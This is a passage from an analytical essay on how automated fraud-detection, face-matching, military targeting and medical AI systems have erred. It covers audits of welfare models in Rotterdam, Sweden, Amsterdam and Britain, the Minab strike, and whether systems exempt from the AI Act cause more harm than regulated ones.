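Rotterdam used its model only to select which welfare recipients to investigate. That is a safer use of a flag, but an investigation could still be intrusive. Investigators reportedly went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes to see who lived with them.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they analysed Rotterdam's fraud-detection model for Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 on about 30,000 people. It combined 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year.

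The journalists spent nearly two years on records requests. Rotterdam eventually gave them the code and the working model, but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It then accidentally disclosed that data in the source code of some charts.

To test the model, the journalists changed particular characteristics for everyone in the data and kept the rest the same. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man.

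Braun and colleagues measured suspicion in these tests, but they couldn't compare error rates between groups because they did not know which individuals had broken the rules. However, they found a good reason to distrust young people's scores. Age influenced the score more than anything else, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880.

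Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the fraud-detection model was only 50% better than random selection. Random checks had found some kind of violation in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" means that the model's selections included violations 50% more often, about two thirds of the people it picked had committed no violation.

The city accepted the journalists' overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the system in 2021. According to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had also criticised the city because people could not find out whether the model had flagged them.

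Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused Lighthouse Reports' requests for three years, and once withheld figures it had already published. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how the Lighthouse Reports journalists instead got their data from the agency's supervisory body. That body had concluded in 2018 that the agency's fraud-detection model did not treat people equally.

The model scored parents who claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and their results. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases. The agency had selected the other 1,047 at random, which made it possible to estimate how often each group of parents made mistakes.

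| Group and comparison | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of a false flag for people who made no mistake | Flags right more or less often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | Slightly less |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | More |
| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | More |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3 times | Over 3 times | Slightly more |

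The agency could defend the disparities in the last three rows on the grounds that flags on those groups were more reliable. It could not defend the disparity for women this way, because the model selected them more often than men and was right about them less often, even though they made no more mistakes in the random checks. The absolute risk of being selected was small for everyone, since the model selected only about one application in 190.

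The agency also counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without checking whether the parent had meant to cheat. In its random sample, 20.2% of applications had at least one wrongly paid day. Nearly a quarter of these counted as fraud, but a four-day threshold would have reduced that share to just over 6%. An agency that can choose its own definition of fraud can make its fraud model look much more necessary.

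The agency replied that being selected was not a disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. However, an honest parent who is selected still has to go through an investigation.

In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, mentions the journalists' article. The agency stopped using the model during the inquiry, and IMY closed the case in November. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* quotes the agency as saying it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the AI Act. The Act may therefore have influenced a system years before its high-risk duties apply, though the inquiry gave the agency another reason to act. The agency has no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

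### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender or ethnic background, and staff could see how each one affected the score. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

Amsterdam cooperated with the journalists from the start, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing personal records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results, and the journalists had to trust its figures, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

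The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Experts then rechecked the flagged applications to see which deserved investigation.

| Result of the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
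| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

One could accurately cite the second row as evidence of bias against foreigners, or the third as evidence of the opposite. The city decided to equalise the figures in the last row, so that each group would bear a similar share of the mistaken investigations.

The city did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom staff had thought worth investigating, it counted Western applicants for more and non-Western applicants for less. It did the reverse for applicants whom staff had cleared. In tests on the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

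In live use between June and August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations but was not noticeably better than staff at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

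The City of Amsterdam had listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages in the official Dutch register of algorithms. Its early tests supported that claim, but readers of the register could not have known that later results would contradict it. Testing before release would not have caught the problem, which appeared only when the city measured errors in live use.

### Britain's benefit advances model

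New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance and repay it later. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. An employee then decides whether to pay, without seeing the risk score or knowing that a model made the referral. This is a better safeguard than ordinary human review, because the employee can't defer to the model.

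Most of the evidence comes from internal audits by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an audit dated February 2024 through a freedom of information request. The audit showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

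A fuller assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag people aged 55 to 65 as people aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be right. It was 49 times as likely to flag people over 65, though they were an unusual group and made up 0.1% of the data.

Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and flags were about equally reliable for both groups. False flags must therefore have been more than twice as common among non-UK nationals.

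DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", but promised to retrain the model. It relied mainly on its safeguards, above all that a person always reviews the evidence and makes the decision. It added that flagged applicants whose requests staff approved typically waited only one extra day. That delay is minor compared with the harm in Michigan, but it matters to someone who has run out of money for food. The figure also excludes honest applicants whose requests staff wrongly refused. DWP counts every refusal as a correct flag, so these mistakes would make the model look more accurate.

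The department did not test for differences by sex or race, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. It reports that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection, but how often its flags are right depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of requests are fraudulent, about 6% of the flags would be right, and if 10% are fraudulent, about 30% would be.

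The model's financial benefit seems modest. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that it directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. DWP also withheld 17 items from the model's public transparency record, saying they could help criminals. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can challenge a refusal to disclose information under freedom of information law, but have no similar route for the transparency record.

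In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the IMA was satisfied, after seeing classified data, that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This finding does not settle why non-UK nationals were flagged so much more often, because other information about a claim can correlate with nationality.

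In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which gave no figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This answer seems to depend on not counting a staff check of a suspicious request as an investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November DWP was testing another model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

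### The SyRI judgment

Dutch judges stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication), a fraud detection system, without knowing its error rate. The system let public bodies combine their records on benefits, taxes, work and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups sued, but the government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the groups nor the judges could test it.

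On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the main reasons were that nobody could check how the system worked and that its use in poor neighbourhoods created a substantial risk of discrimination. The judgment is therefore strong evidence that SyRI lacked safeguards, but it does not show how often the system was wrong.

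The government did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on sharing data to fight crime and fraud, which critics call "Super SyRI".

The Dutch tax administration did far more documented harm by wrongly demanding that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. It used a machine learning model to choose some of the parents it investigated, and the country's data protection authority criticised the model because one of its inputs was whether a parent was a Dutch national. Braun and colleagues note that it remains unclear how much the model contributed to the scandal. Officials punished small mistakes so harshly that families would have been ruined however they had been selected.

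### Face matching at Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had the same base-rate problem when looking for shoplifters, because it scanned large numbers of innocent customers to find a few people on a watchlist. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused it of doing this secretly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The agency can demand a company's internal documents, which customers could not have obtained themselves.

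The FTC found that Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. The system sometimes matched customers to people enrolled thousands of miles away, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. Its watchlist included tens of thousands of low-quality images, some from security cameras and social media, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* notes that Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group.

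According to the FTC, the company had no procedure for tracking false matches and did not make sure that employees used a button for reporting them. The overall error rate is therefore unknown, and the thousands of known mistakes are probably an undercount.

Rite Aid replied that the programme was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that the company had ended it before the investigation began. In December 2023 it settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, so no court tested the allegations.

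### How little is known about banks

There seems to be no public audit of a bank's live fraud model comparable to those in Rotterdam or Sweden. Most of the European evidence came through freedom of information laws, which generally don't apply to banks. Even private contractors working for public bodies can be hard to examine. When Amnesty International studied Danish welfare algorithms, the contractor NNIT declined to give details of its contract, citing confidentiality, according to GIJN.

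The best evidence of wrongly blocked accounts comes from Bank of America, which issued the prepaid cards that several American states used to pay unemployment benefits. In 2022 two federal regulators fined the bank $225 million after finding that, during the pandemic, it had replaced proper investigations with an automated filter that froze people's accounts on the basis of a few simple warning signs. Many then struggled to get their money back. The bank pointed to the huge amount of fraud against pandemic benefit programmes, which was real, but the regulators objected that it had not investigated properly.

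Research on card payments suggests that false alarms are common. Roy Wedge and colleagues, in *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (2017), cite an industry estimate that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent. Their own model, tested on 1.85 million transactions from a large bank, produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, so many of that bank's false alarms were avoidable. The result comes from one bank, though, and a declined card payment usually does less harm than a frozen account.

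*Turning the Tables* (Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset from the fraud detection company Feedzai, made up of artificial applications for new accounts that imitate a real bank's data. About 1% of the applications are fraudulent, and the researchers compare models at a false positive rate of 5%. The opening example uses the same two figures, so its low share of correct flags is realistic for a bank too.

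British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to data the country's financial regulator released in 2023. Nobody outside the banks can tell how many of these closures began with a fraud model, or how many of the customers were innocent. Customers often can't tell whether a fraud model led to their own account's closure, because money-laundering law can forbid a bank from revealing that it has reported someone.

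### The law then and now

No general AI law applied to these organisations' systems when the documented problems occurred, so none of them avoided such a law through an exemption. Other laws did apply, and in several cases they eventually stopped the system. The last column of the table shows how the AI Act would classify a similar system in the EU once the high-risk duties apply.

| System | Main law at the time | Position under the AI Act |
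|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | US unemployment law; constitutional right to due process | High-risk if it counts as AI |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Data protection and equal treatment law | High-risk |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Data protection and equal treatment law | High-risk |
| Sweden's parental benefit model | Data protection and discrimination law | High-risk |
| Britain's advances model | Data protection law; Equality Act 2010 | Probably high-risk |
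| SyRI | Its own legislation; data protection and human rights law | High-risk for benefit checks, if it counts as AI |
| Rite Aid's face matching | US ban on unfair business practices | High-risk |
| Bank of America's filter | US consumer finance law | Not high-risk for a bank's own checks; unclear if it controls benefits for a state |

Public benefit systems would mostly be high-risk because the Act's exception for financial fraud covers credit, not benefits. The British model is a slightly harder case because claimants repay an advance, so a welfare office might argue that it was checking a loan for fraud, which is exempt. A court would probably reject this argument because the advance is part of a benefit, paid early.

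Another limit of the Act is that its definition of AI does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS system, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people, seems to have worked largely in this way, so a European copy might fall outside the Act altogether.

A high-risk classification would not protect claimants immediately either, because older public systems get extra time to comply. If a welfare office started using a model like Rotterdam's in November 2027, the model might not have to comply until August 2030. Retraining it every year, as Rotterdam did, could bring that date forward.

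## Whether exempt systems do worse than regulated ones

The fraud detectors in Michigan, Rotterdam and Sweden show how much damage software can do when no general AI law applies. They don't show whether exemptions make things worse, which would require comparing exempt systems with similar regulated ones.

"Worse" could mean that exempt systems make mistakes more often, that their mistakes do more damage, that the mistakes take longer to discover, or that victims have less chance of a remedy. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

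*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated its error rate at 10%, though the Israeli military disputes parts of the investigation. That is far lower than the error rate of Michigan's fully automatic fraud findings, more than 80% of which were wrong. But 10% of 37,000 would be 3,700 people, and reviewers reportedly took about 20 seconds to decide whom to kill. Lavender's errors could therefore be fatal, whereas Michigan could refund its penalties.

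### A fair comparison

Suppose police and an intelligence service use the same face-matching engine, but the AI Act covers only the police's use. Inspectors with security clearance could draw a random sample of searches from each, hide which organisation ran them, and check every match against what investigators later learned. They would also have to allow for differences in the work, because one organisation may have more blurred photographs, which are harder to match.

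Comparing one exempt user with one regulated user would prove little about exemptions in general. If 20% of regulated systems and 30% of exempt ones caused harm, researchers would need about 290 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

Exempt systems might also have been worse before the law existed, so researchers should measure changes as well. Suppose wrong matches fall from 5% to 3% among regulated police systems after the high-risk duties begin, and from 8% to 7% among exempt intelligence systems over the same period. The gap grows from three points to four. Only that one-point increase could be an effect of the law, and only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

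Many exempt uses are dangerous whatever the law requires. An army that fully complied with the AI Act would still kill more people by mistake than a company that sorts job applications. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a 2015 US strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 US strike that killed ten civilians.

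For most uses, researchers cannot yet compare exempt systems with regulated ones, because the AI Act's high-risk duties and Colorado's rules have not begun to apply. Any effect on error rates would take even longer to appear.

### Twelve harms against two

Even when the duties apply, the public record could mislead researchers. Suppose 20 of 100 regulated systems and 20 of 100 exempt ones cause harm. If 60% of the harms come to light in the regulated group and 10% in the exempt group, the record will contain 12 regulated cases and 2 exempt ones, so the exempt systems will look six times safer even though they cause harm at the same rate.

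The next table keeps the regulated group the same and makes the exempt group worse.

| Exempt systems that cause harm, out of 100 | Exempt cases on record | Regulated cases on record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 60 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 | 10 | 12 |

At these reporting rates, the exempt group would have the better record even if every system in it caused harm. A low count is therefore not evidence of safety unless somebody knows what share of harms is reported.

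Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of harmful systems has been found by comparing two independent searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a regulator finds 12 harmful systems and journalists working separately find 10, including 6 of the regulator's 12. The journalists found half of the regulator's cases, so if they also found half of all harmful systems, there are about 20 in total.

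The method needs some overlap, though. If the regulator and the journalists each find two exempt cases and none match, it gives no usable estimate. It also underestimates the total when the same notorious cases attract everyone's attention.

Rising incident counts are just as hard to interpret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting.

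### What British inspectors count

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees both the police and the intelligence agencies, so his figures come closest to a like-for-like comparison of the two. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, the intelligence agencies reported 333 errors that year, up from 222 in 2023.

Much of the increase came from better checking. MI5 began stricter audits of the reasons its staff recorded for searching bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of data about many people. Its recorded errors of that kind rose from 43 to 113, and most were typing mistakes. MI5 also discovered that it had kept access to a covert camera after the authorisation ended. It then reviewed its procedures and found ten more cases in which cameras had kept taking pictures for too long or staff had cancelled an authorisation late.

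The commissioner found no error in 2024 that met the legal definition of "serious", which requires significant harm to a person and a public interest in telling them. Reportable errors were also rare in requests for communications data (such as who called whom and when), at 1,730, or 0.50% of authorisations. In nine potentially serious cases, police trying to help someone in danger went to the wrong address, but the commissioner decided that the people there had not suffered significant harm.

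The National Crime Agency did not clearly do better than MI5. Its errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47, and the rate showed no sign of falling by the end of the year. MI5 recorded 23 interception errors. Both totals are counts rather than rates, so they don't show which organisation was more careful.

The figures also depend heavily on the agencies' honesty, because the agencies report most of their errors themselves. The commissioner's judgment affects the figures too. McNamara (2019), in *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, counted 24 serious errors in an earlier report but warned that the reporting rules leave some things unclear.

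The largest limitation is that these errors mostly concern permission and record-keeping. If an agency has a valid warrant and its model picks out the wrong person, that need not count as an error. IPCO did not decide until 2024 which AI systems fall within its inspectors' remit. The report came out in December 2025, nearly a year after the period it covers.

### Audits of defence AI

*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, found gaps in the Pentagon's AI strategies and no guidance that clearly defined who was responsible for what. More than two years later, in 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General evaluated the services and governance of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and found that some of the office's work was overdue.

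A more recent audit is more useful because it examined exempt and ordinary agencies in the same way. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. It told all four to collect lessons from their purchases systematically, and all four agreed. The Pentagon was no worse than the others on this point. But GAO did not choose the agencies at random, and the audit covered how they buy AI rather than how often the AI is wrong.

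The audit that would matter most is classified. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists it as a joint evaluation, dated 10 February 2026, of how the government's mapping and imagery agency had integrated Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for finding targets.

The Pentagon has become less able to test its own systems. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. The test office had also not sent Congress a required report on how its reorganisation affected testing, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its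 own oversight*.

### Errors in military targeting

Few measurements of military AI's accuracy are public. Kane and Chaudhry report that in a 2024 evaluation by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. A misidentification doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong strike, because people are supposed to check the system's output, and Maven may have improved since the evaluation. Nobody has published comparable figures for the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

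The best-documented failure of that war was the strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It also cites Bloomberg's findings that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

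It is unclear how much the AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to people who reviewed the target using outdated information, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. In The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that the targeting platform had warned users to recheck the old intelligence. Officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Better testing of Maven might therefore not have prevented the strike, but a rule against approving targets with unresolved warnings could have.

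The case also shows that a military can discover a mistake without publicly admitting it. According to CNN's account in Egypt Independent, evidence of an accidental American strike began to emerge within a week, and in April investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which ran the campaign. More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) found no final public accounting. The Pentagon still had not published its findings by late October.

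An older case suggests that some harms from military AI are never recorded as AI harms. In February 2024, US airstrikes in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Weeks later, a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but Central Command afterwards said it "did not know" whether AI had been used, according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026). Without knowing which strikes involved AI, a military command can't calculate an error rate for them.

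Shabibi (2026), working with the monitoring group Airwars, comes closest to a before-and-after comparison in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He reports that civilian deaths rose when the US military introduced Maven, and he found no evidence that it made targeting more accurate.

One of his cases is a 2019 raid in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying farm workers home. Two of them died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm.

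This is evidence against the claim that AI makes war safer for civilians. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the additional deaths, because the number of strikes and the places an army attacks also change over time. It also can't be used to measure the effect of an exemption, because American military systems were outside civilian AI rules both before and after Maven arrived. The comparison is only between war with Maven and war without it.

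### Recalls of medical devices

The best statistics come from medicine, where only some AI products are tested on patients before they reach the market. Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States go through a pathway called 510(k), which does not require this testing.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices with the government's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, some more than once. Faulty diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

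Devices without reported clinical validation had an estimated 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At those odds, if manufacturers recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of the others. The estimate adjusts for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company.

This comparison largely avoids the reporting problem, because the same recall rules apply to both groups. But manufacturers chose whether to run a clinical test, and those that skipped one may have been careless in other ways. A recall also means that a fault was found, which may not have harmed a patient. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch quickly, but their devices may also have more users who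 notice faults.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found a weaker association. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices it followed. Devices with no information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there could be no true difference. Fewer recalls and a different definition of missing evidence may partly explain why this result differs from the earlier one.

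Together, the two studies moderately support the idea that untested AI fails more often. They apply best to partial exemptions. A manufacturer that skips clinical tests still has to deal with a regulator when its device fails, whereas a scope exclusion can remove both the tests and the regulator.

### Comparisons between countries and dates

No published study seems to compare harm before and after lawmakers created an exemption, or between countries with and without one. Schwab and colleagues compared AI rules in 20 jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, but did not compare what happened to people under those rules.

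A comparison of Texas and Illinois could test whether exempt systems do worse. Texas dropped its consent requirement for anti-fraud facial recognition in January 2026, while Illinois kept its requirement for shops. Researchers could follow one retail chain in both states and count wrongful matches before and after the change. They would need the chain's own records, because shoppers who don't know about the cameras won't complain about them.

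### The case that exemptions do harm

Critics can argue that a substitute control lasts only as long as the people it restrains want to keep it. The Pentagon's civilian harm programme, launched in 2022, called for planners to map civilians' locations before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

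The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) later evaluated how the Pentagon had carried out the plan and found that departments had stopped paying for the programme's data platform and had lost or reassigned many of its staff (The Intercept, 2026). Civilian harm specialists did not assess the school in Minab before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. A specialist who compared recent satellite images with old ones would probably have noticed the school.

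In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add that the supposed arms race with China has led developers to accept lower safety standards for military AI than engineers set for nuclear power during the Cold War. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their argument is conceptual and has no outcome data, but the cuts to the test office are consistent with it.

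However, critics can't assume that legislation would have lasted. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they began, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. A statute also might not have prevented the Minab strike, since officials ignored warnings they already had. The critics' argument is strongest about what happens after a strike, because a statute could have required a report to an independent body by a fixed date.

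### The case that substitute controls are enough

Defenders of exemptions can point to Britain, where the commissioner found no serious error in 2024. They can add that ordinary law did not stop Michigan from falsely accusing thousands of people, and that GAO found the same weakness in civilian agencies as in the Pentagon.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to learn from mistakes. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures after the Minab strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to automatically compare proposed targets with public maps, a check that might have revealed the school.

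The British evidence supports only oversight like Britain's, which has independent staff, a legal right to see the files and a duty to publish. It doesn't support trusting an agency to inspect itself. Even in Britain, the figures are little help in judging how accurate the AI is. Central Command's changes may be good, but outsiders can't judge whether they address the cause of the strike while the investigation is unpublished.

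The defence of exempt systems is weakest on remedies. Victims in Michigan got refunds after waiting years, but the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Al-Rawi's family told Airwars that they had received no apology.
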